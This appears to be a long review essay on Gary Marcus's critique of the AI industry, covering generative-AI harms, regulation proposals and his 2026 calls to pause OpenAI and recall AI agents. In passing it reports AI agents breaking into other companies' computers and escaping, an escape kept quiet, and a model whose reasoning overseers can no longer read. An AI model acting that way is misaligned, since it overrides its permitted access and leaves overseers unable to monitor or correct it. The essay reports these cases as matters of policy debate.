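Marcus thinks about half of this comes from greed and half from the companies not knowing how to fix the problems. With the artist Reid Southen, he showed that image generators asked for an Italian plumber would produce Nintendo's Mario. A human illustrator would know not to copy Mario, or could at least say where the idea came from. The generator can't identify its sources, because training breaks millions of pictures into statistical fragments and keeps no record of where each one came from. A user who gets a copy of a less famous picture may therefore never find out. Marcus had criticized the same opacity in *Rebooting AI*, but here it harms the people whose work is copied.

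Marcus's argument about money mostly concerns what investors reward. When OpenAI's founders announced it in 2015, they promised to work free of financial obligations. Nine years later, according to Marcus, Microsoft was due roughly half of OpenAI's first $92 billion in profits. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", and soon after the Sydney episode Microsoft laid off a team that worked on responsible AI. Venture capital makes things worse, in Marcus's view. Fund managers collect a fee of around 2% of the money they invest, whether or not the investment pays off, so they like plausible ideas that can absorb a billion dollars. This makes it easier to sell them on building a bigger network than on an untested neurosymbolic system.

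### Hype, doom and lobbying

*How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate the public* (Marcus, 2024), an excerpt from the second part of the book, describes how the companies keep public support. The simplest method is to promise a lot and rely on nobody checking. In October 2019 OpenAI released a video of a robot hand solving a Rubik's Cube. Marcus read the paper behind it and found that other people had worked out the intellectual part (which face to turn next) years earlier, and that the cube had Bluetooth sensors inside. In December 2023 Google published a video in which its model Gemini seemed to chat about a drawing as someone made it. Google's share price briefly rose 5%, but the company had put the video together from still images and dubbed the conversation afterwards.

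These examples hold up well, and Google conceded the point about its video. Marcus's forecast in the same chapter has done less well so far. He guessed that OpenAI would turn out to be the WeWork of AI, referring to the office-rental firm whose valuation collapsed in 2019. Investors valued OpenAI at $86 billion when he made that guess, and in September 2026 Reuters reported that it was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The collapse hasn't happened, but the higher valuation doesn't refute Marcus, because he says hype produces high valuations.

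Another tactic is to play down the harm. In May 2023 Microsoft's chief economist, Michael Schwarz, argued against regulating AI before anyone had suffered "at least a thousand dollars' worth of damage". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had written in late 2022 that language models had been around for four years and nobody could point to a victim. Marcus compares both men to the cigarette companies, which kept asking for better evidence when there was already plenty. A fraud in early 2024 far exceeded Schwarz's threshold. A finance worker in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, paid out about $25 million after a video call on which the other participants, including the chief financial officer, were deepfakes.

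Marcus's most contentious claim is that talk of imminent doom is also a sales technique. It makes the product sound very powerful, and a government worrying about extinction has less time to deal with copyright. He notes that dozens of technology leaders signed a statement in May 2023 comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and then kept developing AI at full speed. He told Hendrix that the worst culprit might be Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had said that AI might kill everyone within a few years but had done nothing to slow the race.

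This is a fair description of what the companies did in 2023 and 2024, but a weak account of their motives. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, signed the same statement, and neither was selling a chatbot. (Marcus cites both approvingly, against LeCun, a few pages later.) The part about nobody slowing down is also out of date. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026, after its agents had broken into another company's computers, and in September Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. Marcus could reply that OpenAI paused only because of the break-in.

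On policy, Marcus warns that the public could lose in two ways: companies could write the rules themselves, or no rules could be passed. The New York Review of Books gives an example from Europe, where technology companies spent more than €100 million in a year trying to make the EU's AI Act voluntary. That sum seems too high for one law, and it is close to a well-known estimate by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, of what the whole industry spent on all its lobbying in Brussels. In the *Washington Free Beacon*, Michael Rosen, a fellow of the American Enterprise Institute, replied that the biggest companies mostly want regulation because it keeps out smaller rivals. Marcus would probably agree, since he also warns about companies writing the rules.

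### The case against Sam Altman

Altman gets more attention than anyone else because he and Marcus both testified under oath at the Senate hearing in May 2023. When Senator John Kennedy asked Altman about his finances, Altman said, "I have no equity in OpenAI", and that he did the job because he loved it. Marcus writes that Altman left out an important indirect stake. He owned stock in Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, and Y Combinator owned stock in OpenAI. Marcus thinks the stake was probably worth tens of millions of dollars. Altman also didn't mention that he was the legal owner of OpenAI's venture capital fund.

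Altman's sentence was literally true, so Marcus is accusing him of an omission rather than a lie. The Y Combinator stake supports the charge better than the fund does, though Marcus doesn't show how he arrived at the stake's value. OpenAI said that it had put the fund in Altman's name for convenience and that he had no financial interest in it, and in the spring of 2024 it transferred control of the fund to someone else.

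Marcus also makes a charge that doesn't stand up. He reports that Altman posted on Reddit that OpenAI had achieved AGI internally, "when no such thing had actually happened". Altman did post that, in September 2023, but he soon edited the comment to say he was joking, and Marcus leaves this out of the excerpt.

The best evidence is about regulation. At the same hearing, Altman asked the Senate to regulate AI. Eight days later, in London, he said OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he backed down within days. *Time* reported the following month that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken the draft. Someone could honestly want one law and dislike another, but OpenAI's conduct in Europe is a reason to read Altman's Senate testimony with some care.

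Marcus's forecast about Altman's OpenAI is harder to judge. He told Hendrix that the company would fail to earn enough from businesses and would become a surveillance company, perhaps selling users' data to governments. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, which is a step towards the social media business he fears. There is no good evidence that it has sold users' data to governments, which would be a much bigger step.

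### What reviewers made of the diagnosis

Most reviewers accepted the book's description of the companies. The *New York Review of Books* called it a "short but mighty broadside". In *Necessary steps to regulate AI*, a review for the left-wing *Morning Star*, Baldwin thought Marcus's politics were soft socialism that only looked radical next to what the companies were doing. The *Los Angeles Review of Books* was more measured in an endorsement collected by Penguin Random House, recommending the book to people who didn't already know the main worries about generative AI. A Goodreads reviewer found nothing new in it, having already been familiar with those worries.

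Jewell, in *Book Commentary*, complained that Marcus blames the companies and overlooks everyone else. People download pirated software, give up their privacy for small conveniences and barely heard AI mentioned in the 2024 presidential campaign, so it is hard to see them rising up over stolen training data. In Ipsos surveys cited by The New York Review of Books, more than 70% of Americans did want safety standards for AI, and 83% did not trust the companies to develop it responsibly. But people can hold an opinion without voting on it, and Jewell is right that Marcus says little about that difference.

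Rosen thought Marcus had exaggerated nearly all of the threats, and that most came from the people who program AI rather than from the software. He also objected that Marcus gives little evidence that political fakes do more damage than the distortions people have always produced by hand. Researchers have since collected some evidence on this question.

### Elections

Marcus made a modest prediction that AI-generated propaganda would influence many of the 2024 elections in one way or another, and a frightening one that fair elections might disappear.

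Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, tested the general idea in December 2024, in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They examined every case in *Wired* magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections around the world. In 39 of the 78 cases, they found no intent to deceive. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that making something similar without AI, such as by hiring an actor or someone good with Photoshop, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They concluded that lies had never been in short supply, and that people mostly believe false stories that suit what they already think, so a crude fake works about as well as a polished one.

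The study is limited because *Wired* could only list what journalists had noticed. It would have missed thousands of fake comments written by an LLM, and Marcus worried most about cheap text. At a few hundred dollars each, ten thousand fakes would also cost millions. Still, other counts support the study's finding. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the major elections of 2024. Meta had an interest in reporting a low figure, but it also had the data needed to calculate one.

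The two cases Marcus relied on most look weaker now. He wrote that the leading candidate in Slovakia's 2023 election lost at the last minute, perhaps because of a deepfaked recording. But the winning party, Smer, had led most polls for months and won by about 23% to 18%. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik, who studied the case in *Beyond the Deepfake Hype* (2024), thought the recording's effect had been overstated. In the other case, a robocall in New Hampshire used a fake Joe Biden voice to tell Democrats to stay at home. A political consultant had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. Biden won the primary anyway, and the Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant $6 million.

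So the frightening prediction did not come true in 2024, and Rosen's objection was largely right for that year. LeCun was partly right too. He had said language models would not help distribute misinformation, and distribution still seems to be the hard part. But this evidence is two years old, and fake video has since become much better and cheaper. The next big American test is the midterm elections in November 2026.

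### Persuasion

A fake recording is a fairly old-fashioned sort of propaganda, but a machine that argues with each voter separately would be new. Experiments on this kind of persuasion support Marcus's warning.

In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults talk about politics with one of 19 LLMs. The conversations covered 707 issues, and the researchers measured people's opinions before and after. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to about 50% more persuasive, a bigger gain than using a larger model. With this training, a small model that anyone can download matched a much larger one from OpenAI. Packing the conversation with factual claims was the most persuasive strategy, but the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

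This experimental result closely matches Marcus's description of a machine that is fluent, confident and careless about the truth. It also means that a system can be persuasive without being the most capable one.

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues at Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, went further by comparing AI with expert persuaders. The AI beat champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donations are better evidence of persuasion than survey answers, which people can change just to be polite.

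Some evidence suggests that AI can also influence people more subtly. Marcus cites an experiment by Maurice Jakesch, Mor Naaman and colleagues in which people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of the roughly 1,500 participants a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Those participants wrote more in favour of that side, and their own opinions shifted the same way in a survey afterwards. Many hadn't noticed that the assistant was biased.

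Whether any of this changes elections is still unknown. In the experiments people agreed to sit down and talk to a chatbot, usually for payment. A campaign has to find voters who will do that, which brings back the problem of distribution. (A company whose chatbot already has hundreds of millions of users doesn't have that problem, and this is the possibility that worries Marcus when he writes about subtle biases in systems that a few people control.)

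### Biology

On bioweapons, Marcus cites a 2023 study by Anjali Gopal, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues on whether releasing models openly would help people obtain pandemic viruses. They held a hackathon in which 17 participants tried to learn from Meta's Llama 2 how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. A version with its safeguards removed gave some of them nearly all the information they needed. But the study had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it couldn't show how much the model added. It also measured only what people learned, and growing a virus requires laboratory skill too.

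Hong and colleagues dealt with both problems in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading LLMs of mid-2025. Over the summer of 2025, both groups worked in a real laboratory on harmless tasks, such as growing cells and copying pieces of DNA, that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

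Only 5.2% of the LLM group completed the core sequence, against 6.6% of the group without LLMs. That is about four people against five, so the difference means nothing. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the main result also can't rule out that LLMs help a useful amount. The separate tasks are slightly more informative. The LLM group did better on four of the five, and 68.8% of them managed to grow cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that LLMs made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (a big help).

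This trial is the best evidence anyone has on the question, and it suggests that in mid-2025 a chatbot could not turn a beginner into a virologist. That supports Marcus's doubts about AI's abilities more than his warning about biological misuse. But the models have improved a great deal since, and nobody seems to have repeated the trial with the new ones. It also didn't test trained biologists, who are more worrying to begin with, so in late 2026 the threat of biological misuse can't yet be judged.

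### Intimate deepfakes

Marcus was right about intimate deepfakes, and if anything he understated the problem, although his evidence was poor. He wrote that deepfake pornography was perhaps doubling every six months. The article he cited is from 2021, before the programs that now do most of the damage existed, and is about videos made by experts. The New York Review of Books gave more relevant figures, reporting that 98% of the deepfakes found online in 2023 were pornographic and that 99% of those showed women.

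The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, identified 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. It can count only the videos its analysts find, so some of the rise may come from changes in where they looked, but those changes would be unlikely to explain a more than 250-fold increase. UNICEF reported in February 2026, from surveys in 11 countries, that at least 1.2 million children said someone had turned pictures of them into sexual deepfakes in the previous year.

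The clearest case also supports what Marcus says about companies. At the end of December 2025, X made it easy for users to edit any picture on the site with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and many used it to undress women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the images Grok posted over 11 days and estimated that it had made about three million sexualised images, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The group has long opposed Musk, but *The New York Times*'s own count was also well over a million. The company restricted the feature after governments had started to threaten it. An image editor of ordinary quality was enough to cause this harm once a company was willing to release it.

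### Fraud

Fraud has developed much as Marcus expected. In 2024, Fred Heiding and colleagues tested phishing emails on 101 volunteers. An LLM looked each person up online, wrote a personalized email and sent it, with no human help. Of the recipients of these emails, 54% clicked on the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary spam. The advantage for a criminal is mainly the lower cost, because experts need time to research and write each email, while the LLM can produce a thousand more for almost nothing.

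The amount of money people lose this way is harder to measure. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted more than 22,000 complaints involving AI in 2025, with losses of about $893 million, or about 4% of the nearly $21 billion lost to all the internet crime reported to it. The true share is probably higher, since a victim usually can't tell whether a person or a program wrote the message. The warning has come true in that AI has added to online fraud, but most of that fraud would exist without it.

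Market manipulation, by contrast, has produced little beyond isolated scares. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon made American share prices dip for a few minutes. It is too early to dismiss the threat, because a careful manipulator would try not to leave evidence. The threat of cyberattacks is better established since the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026.

### Mistakes, and the bill for them

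Rosen thought hallucination was a shrinking problem, partly because users had learned not to take chatbots at face value, but some lawyers had not. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court cases in which someone submitted material that an AI had made up, usually citations of judgments that don't exist. It had passed 1,000 cases by the spring of 2026. That is a tiny fraction of the many millions of cases courts hear, though the database only includes people who got caught. These people had a professional duty to check and a judge could fine them, yet the number of cases rose while the models were getting more accurate, which looks like the overreliance Marcus described.

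Defamation has done less damage than Marcus feared. In 2023, ChatGPT generated a false claim for a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, had been accused of embezzling money. Walters sued, and in May 2025 a court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had quickly worked out that the story was false and it hadn't spread. Other cases may go differently, but a false statement in a private chat can ruin a reputation only if it reaches someone who believes it.

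A study that Valentin Hofmann and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024 counts against Rosen's argument that bias vanishes once a company cleans up its data. They gave LLMs the same content in standard American English and in African American English, and asked the models to guess the speaker's job or to judge a hypothetical criminal case. The models gave speakers of African American English less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them and to sentence them to death. Training with human feedback had removed openly racist statements about Black people but left this hidden prejudice in place. The speakers were hypothetical, so the study doesn't show how many real applicants have been turned down for jobs. Marcus told Hendrix that discrimination in hiring was almost certain, when "likely" would have been safer.

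As for the harms that companies leave others to bear, neither side has clearly won the argument over copyright so far. Rosen wrote that chatbots mostly produce new work in the style of old work, much as human authors do. In June 2025 a federal judge in California broadly agreed with that reasoning and ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train Claude on books it had bought, but could not lawfully keep a library of millions of pirated ones. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. Marcus was therefore right that a company had taken books without paying for them, but the ruling does not support his broader view that training on someone's work without permission is theft.

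The environmental warning is justified but easy to exaggerate. Baldwin repeats a forecast by the International Energy Agency that electricity demand from data centres, cryptocurrencies and AI could grow within three years by as much as Germany uses. That was the top of the agency's range, and the bottom was as much as Sweden uses. In 2025 the agency estimated that all data centres had used about 1.5% of the world's electricity the year before. It expected their consumption to roughly double by 2030, though people who live near new ones may be affected well before the rest of the world.

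In a 2026 post quoted in Twyman's *Is AI Already Conscious?*, Marcus writes that outside coding, brainstorming and a few other uses, generative AI "has been a net negative for society". He adds harms that weren't among the original twelve, including damage to schools and universities, users' delusions, and the risk that overborrowing for data centres causes a recession. He may be right about the net effect, but nobody has shown it. The studies of deepfakes, fraud and the rest measure harm, and a net figure would also require an estimate of how much hundreds of millions of people benefit from the same products. Marcus doesn't try to estimate that.

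## The regulation Marcus asks for

Marcus was asking for laws against these harms before he wrote a book about them. In May 2023 Marcus told the Senate subcommittee that the country faced a "perfect storm of corporate irresponsibility, widespread deployment, lack of adequate regulation and inherent unreliability". Senator John Kennedy then asked each witness for two or three reforms they would make if they were king or queen for a day. Marcus named three:

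- A safety review before wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carries out on new medicines. If a company wants to put a product in front of a hundred million people, somebody else should look at it first.
- A nimble agency that keeps watching products after their release and has the authority to call them back.
- Funding for research into AI that can reason about what it is doing, since he thought current systems were poor at behaving honestly.

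He also suggested a cabinet-level organisation for AI and said the world might eventually need an international body for AI safety, as neutral as CERN, the European physics laboratory. He and Anka Reuel, a computer scientist, had proposed such a body in *The Economist* a month earlier.

Altman's answer to Kennedy sounded similar. He wanted an agency to license companies building AI above a certain level of capability, and he wanted outside audits. But Altman's licence would depend on how capable a system was, whereas Marcus's review would depend on how many people would use it. A mediocre chatbot with a huge audience would need Marcus's review but might not need Altman's licence. Marcus's criterion suits his worries better, because most of the harms he lists require only a cheap and fluent system. The third witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, preferred to regulate particular uses of AI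 and to build on existing agencies.

Marcus wants a new agency mostly so that regulation can keep pace with AI. He told Hendrix that Senator Dick Durbin had seemed to agree with him that the Senate is too slow to write a law for each new model, such as GPT-5 after GPT-4. Nobody expects senators to study the trial results for the weight-loss drug Wegovy, Marcus said, because the FDA employs people who understand medicine. He praised the Federal Trade Commission for using its existing powers against fraud, but he thought ten people in ten agencies, each giving AI a little attention, could not keep up. He also doubted that Congress would create the agency soon, since it would take jurisdiction from so many other agencies.

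The comparison with medicines is useful because it puts the burden of proof on the company. A drug company tests a new drug on progressively larger groups of people, and can't sell it until the FDA decides that the benefits outweigh the risks for a particular illness. An American AI company can release a chatbot without having to show anything similar. The comparison is weaker in other ways, because a drug has a fixed formula and a stated purpose, while people use the same chatbot for homework, legal advice and companionship, and its makers can change it overnight. An AI agency would have to decide which uses to test and how big a change requires a new review.

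### The eleven demands

The third part of *Taming Silicon Valley* sets out what Marcus calls "eleven demands that should be non-negotiable". *Gary Marcus' New Book "Taming Silicon Valley"* (2024), a review from the Danish think tank DataEthics.eu, lists all eleven. The book's publicity promised eight suggestions, which may be left over from an earlier draft.

Marcus's first demand is for data rights. He wants companies to get permission from the people whose work they use for training, and to pay them. OpenAI told the House of Lords that it would be impossible to train the leading models without copyrighted material. Marcus replies that OpenAI could license it. His second demand is for privacy, which concerns what people reveal without meaning to publish it. Users confide in chatbots, and many employers reserve the right to record every keystroke. Marcus points out that a company could use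 those recordings to train software to replace those employees.

Transparency would help enforce data rights. Marcus told Hendrix that he wanted a manifest, a list of everything in a model's training data. Without one, an illustrator can't easily show that a company used her pictures. But a manifest wouldn't reveal which pictures shaped a particular image, because image generators don't record that. Companies would probably have to pay for training on a work, since they couldn't count how often the finished model drew on it.

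The fourth demand is liability. Marcus blames much of the damage done by social media on Section 230, part of a 1996 law that protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. He doesn't want AI companies to have the same protection. Whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's own sentences is unsettled, though the two politicians who wrote it, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said it doesn't. Even without that protection, there is a gap in the law, because defamation law usually considers what the speaker knew or intended, and a machine has no intentions, as Marcus pointed out to Hendrix.

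AI literacy, or teaching the public how these systems work and fail, is probably the weakest protection of the eleven. Some lawyers filed citations that AI had invented, even though they had every reason to know better. Literacy may matter more politically, because Marcus is counting on voters to care about AI policy as much as immigration or the economy.

Four demands concern who oversees the companies. Marcus wants independent oversight because "the fox can't guard the henhouse", a phrase the Washington Free Beacon quotes from the book. Rosen, the reviewer, thinks industry associations could write enforceable rules and do the job better than governments. Marcus also wants oversight in layers, so that one missed fault doesn't become a disaster. In aviation, for example, one group of officials approves an aircraft's design, others check the airlines that fly it, and a separate board investigates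 crashes. The ninth demand is for the standing agency he described to the Senate.

The tenth is international governance, including a legally binding treaty. Jewell thought Marcus's approving reference to Henry Kissinger's "global AI order" showed how far Marcus was from ordinary voters. A treaty would at least deal with the practical problem that a company can move its servers to whichever country has the weakest rules.

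Marcus intends the remaining two demands to change what companies build. He would use taxes to reward AI that benefits society and discourage AI that harms it. This is one of the vaguer ideas on the list, since the tax office would have to define beneficial AI and every company would claim to meet the definition. He also wants the government to pay for research into trustworthy AI. He told Hendrix that Washington had long funded medicine and aeronautics, but that private companies now far outspent it on AI and nearly all backed the same method. Public money could go to approaches they neglect, such as the hybrids he and Davis recommended in *Rebooting AI*. Marcus has a stake in this demand because he has spent his career arguing for those approaches, but funding some alternatives would be reasonable even if he turned out to be wrong about LLMs.

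Jewell mentions universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, as another of Marcus's solutions. It isn't one of the eleven headings.

### A hiring program under Marcus's scheme

Suppose a company builds a program that reads job applications and recommends whom to interview. Marcus gave Hendrix an example of what might go wrong. In the past, few ballet dancers became programmers, so a system that learns from past hiring will probably mark down a dancer who applies for a programming job, even though dancers now often become programmers. Here is roughly how his scheme would handle the program, including some added details that a law would need to settle.

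Before training, the company gets permission to use old applications and lists them in its manifest, along with the text used to train the underlying LLM. It then submits the program to the agency with evidence of its benefits and risks. Independent testers run pairs of applications that are identical except for one detail, such as whether the applicant used to dance. If the dancers score lower, the agency can refuse to approve the program, or allow a trial with a few employers while the company tries to fix the fault.

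Suppose the program passes and thousands of employers buy it. In the second year the company switches to a newer LLM, and the program starts rejecting applicants over fifty. The agency learns of this from complaints or by repeating the tests, and orders the company to withdraw the new version. A rejected applicant also sues. The manifest and test results give her evidence that she could hardly have collected herself, and the company can't escape liability by saying that nobody meant to discriminate. If she wins, the company has to pay for a loss that she would otherwise have borne.

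A court would still have to decide how much the employer, the company that sold the program and the company that made the LLM should each pay. American courts have started to address this question. In 2024 a federal judge in California let Derek Mobley, a job applicant, sue the software company Workday over its screening tools, although Workday was not the employer that had turned him down.

Marcus told Hendrix that no laws let anyone audit such programs, which wasn't quite right. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to get an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools every year and publish the results. But when researchers checked 391 employers a few months later, they found audits from only 18. The researchers couldn't tell how many employers were breaking the law, because it largely lets employers decide whether their software counts as an automated hiring tool.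 This is decent evidence for Marcus's view that checks should come in layers, because the audit rule did little when nobody but the employers had the job of finding out which companies it applied to.

### What he has supported, and what became law

California's SB 1047 was the first big test of whether an American state would regulate the most powerful models. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire an outside auditor every year. The state's attorney general could have sued if a developer's carelessness led to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. In August 2024 Marcus argued in *Fortune* that Governor Gavin Newsom should sign the bill, but said it would not be nearly enough. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, twelve days after *Taming Silicon Valley* came out.

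SB 1047 would have provided some independent oversight and some liability, but only for disasters. It didn't cover faked nudes, biased hiring or unpaid illustrators. Marcus supported it anyway, so he evidently doesn't think governments have to deal with everyday harms before they pass laws about rare catastrophes.

The Washington Free Beacon also describes him as a strong proponent of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024. He told Hendrix that Europeans had some protection while Americans were "sitting ducks". Two years later, the difference in protection is smaller but still large.

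| Demand | Nearest rule in the EU | Nearest rule in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Data rights | Copyright owners can opt out of commercial data mining | Courts decide case by case |
| Privacy | General data protection law since 2018 | State laws, but no general federal law |
| Transparency | Developers publish a summary of training data | The same in California since January 2026 |
| Liability | Product liability law extends to software from December 2026 | Ordinary lawsuits |
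| AI literacy | The AI Act as passed told companies to train their staff | A 2025 executive order on AI in schools |
| Independent oversight | The European Commission can test large models itself | Mostly voluntary testing |
| Layered oversight | Companies, national regulators and the Commission each have duties | Safety plans and incident reports in California |
| Incentives for good AI | No general tax break for safer AI | No general tax break for safer AI |
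| An AI agency | An AI Office within the Commission | Congress has not created one |
| International governance | Signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in 2024 | Signed the same convention |
| Research into trustworthy AI | Public grants | Public grants |

Some of these matches are loose. European copyright owners have to tell AI companies not to use their work, whereas Marcus wants the companies to ask first. A training data summary describes broad categories and large sources, which is much less than a full manifest. The Council of Europe's convention, which DataEthics.eu presents as a step towards the treaty Marcus wants, mainly binds public authorities and gives each country considerable freedom over how to deal with private companies.

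The AI Act differs most from Marcus's proposals in not requiring approval before a model is released, which was the first reform he asked the Senate for. Developers of the largest general-purpose models do have to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act is closer to what Marcus wants after release, since the Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. His imaginary hiring program would count as high-risk in Europe and need testing, documentation and human supervision, but in July 2026 the EU postponed the requirements for such systems to December 2027.

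California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the closest thing to a successor to SB 1047 in the United States. It requires large developers to publish a safety plan, follow it, report critical incidents to the state and not retaliate against whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act is similar and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. Both laws rely on disclosure. A company that publishes a weak plan and follows it may well be complying, whereas Marcus wants an official who can tell the company that its plan isn't good enough.

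### Pausing OpenAI

Marcus's demands became much harsher in the autumn of 2026, though he had supported a pause before. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. By the time of *Taming Silicon Valley* he was asking for checks and balances instead.

On 4 September 2026, the day after OpenAI began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, Marcus (2026) called in *Pause OpenAI, now* for Congress or the White House to shut the company down temporarily. He was reacting partly to a report that OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks about another escape by its agents. He also objected to Astra because it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Many LLMs write out their reasoning before answering, and staff can read it for signs that a model is about to do something harmful. Marcus thought OpenAI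 had given up one of the few available safety checks for a modest gain in performance.

He suggested receivership, in which an outsider takes control of a company until its main problems are fixed. He said he wouldn't trust OpenAI until it had replaced Altman and Greg Brockman, its president. So his condition for ending the pause concerned the company's leadership as well as its safety practices. He also wanted Congress to investigate whether OpenAI deserved sanctions.

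Receivership is an odd fit for OpenAI. Courts usually appoint a receiver to protect creditors, and regulators take over failing banks to protect depositors, but OpenAI was solvent and people were worried about its products. Congress would probably have to pass a new law first, and the emergency Marcus had in mind could be over by then. In the same post, he put the chance of a major cyber incident attributable to OpenAI within twelve months at "certainly over 50%". That forecast is easier to assess, because by September 2027 people should be able to check whether such an incident has happened, provided they can agree on what counts as major.

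Marcus cites Brockman as saying that White House officials had vetted Astra before its release and approved it. This resembles the pre-release review Marcus had requested in 2023, but it did not satisfy him. Nobody outside the government knew what the officials had tested or why they had approved the model, and he inferred from the approval that they had ignored the loss of readable reasoning.

### The boycott

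Five days later, in September, Marcus asked the public to join a boycott. He had seen Congress put nothing substantial to a vote since he testified, and he wrote in his appeal that he had "lost faith in our government". He still preferred government action and described the boycott as a last resort.

He had also proposed a boycott in 2024, in the epilogue of *Taming Silicon Valley*, but for different reasons. That time he wanted people to avoid companies that didn't pay artists and writers. He told Hendrix that six months without customers would have an amazing effect on firms that depend heavily on investors' expectations. Users could come back once the companies had licensed their training data and dealt with discrimination. He added that he didn't use generative AI himself and was fine without it.

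Marcus's main condition in 2026 was control over AI. He wants companies to pause work on untrustworthy AI and cut off its access to the internet until they "get their house in order", with better answers on both the technology and the politics.

That condition is hard to apply. Marcus asks in one place for AI that follows instructions reliably and consistently, and in another he suggests starting over with determinism as the main goal. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, but the output can be wrong. Engineers can make an LLM nearly deterministic by having it always pick the most likely next word, and it would then give the same wrong birthplace for Harry Shearer every time. Reliability is therefore the better test, but someone would have to decide how much is enough. Regulators set such thresholds for airlines and drug companies, which is another argument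 for the agency Marcus asked for in 2023.

Another objection to a pause is that China would carry on. Marcus answers that it is time to make a deal with China. He also quotes the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks that if companies build something they consider dangerous because China will build it anyway, they had better be very sure that China will. Neither point shows that China would agree to a pause or keep to one, but they do put some of the burden of proof on the companies.

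### Self-regulation and the recall of agents

On 29 September, Trump met the heads of several AI companies at the White House. The Associated Press reported that they signed a voluntary accord promising internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board to oversee safety. Marcus rejected the approach in an interview that day, PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). He also discussed the need for independent evaluators, according to the accompanying lesson plan, PBS News Hour Classroom's *Should AI companies be allowed to 'self-regulate'?* (2026). An external auditor partly meets his demand for independent oversight, but a company could ignore the auditor without breaking the law.

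He repeated the criticism on Fox Business on 5 October, the day the New York City Council held a hearing on the risks of AI. As Moriarty reports, he said letting companies police themselves left infrastructure vulnerable.

By 10 October, Marcus was asking for something more specific, a temporary recall of AI agents. He made the request to the Trump administration in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026), after *The New York Times* reported that Anthropic's agents had also misbehaved. He had already thought OpenAI was handling its agents badly, and now he concluded that the whole current generation of agents was faulty. He argued that companies should take them off the market until they can fix them, as they would a car with defective brakes. The administration had asked companies to disclose more, which he compared to asking criminals for monthly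 reports on their crimes.

The recall would cover fewer products than the boycott. A chatbot that only answers questions could stay on sale, and presumably so could an agent that works on a company's own files without an internet connection. Marcus had already wanted his agency to have the power to recall products in 2023. A federal agency can order a recall of cars when it finds a safety defect, and the manufacturer then has to offer a remedy, usually a free repair. No American agency has a comparable power designed for AI agents. There is also no agreed test of whether an agent's "brakes" work, so it isn't clear what a company would have to show to put its product back on sale.

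Recalling an agent would in one respect be easier than recalling a car, because OpenAI and Anthropic run their agents on servers they control or rent and could cut off customers within hours. But people also build agents from models that anyone can download, and no company can take those copies back. In 2024 Marcus criticised Meta for deciding by itself to release Llama 2 for download, because everyone would suffer if Meta had misjudged the risk.

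## How Marcus joins doubt about AGI to fear of catastrophe

Marcus wants AI agents off the market because he thinks they understand too little of what they are doing, whereas many others who want this fear that the agents are getting too clever. He has written about extreme risks from AI since at least 2012, long before anyone was selling such agents, and has changed his mind about some of those risks.

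### Dopamine drips and paper clips

In a 2012 *New Yorker* article, "Moral Machines", Marcus imagined an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure. He thought it might put everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in pleasure, like a genie that grants what people ask for "rather than what we truly desire". Richard Loosemore quoted the passage in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* as an example of a mistake. He objected that a machine clever enough to put everyone on a drip would also be clever enough to notice that nobody had meant that.

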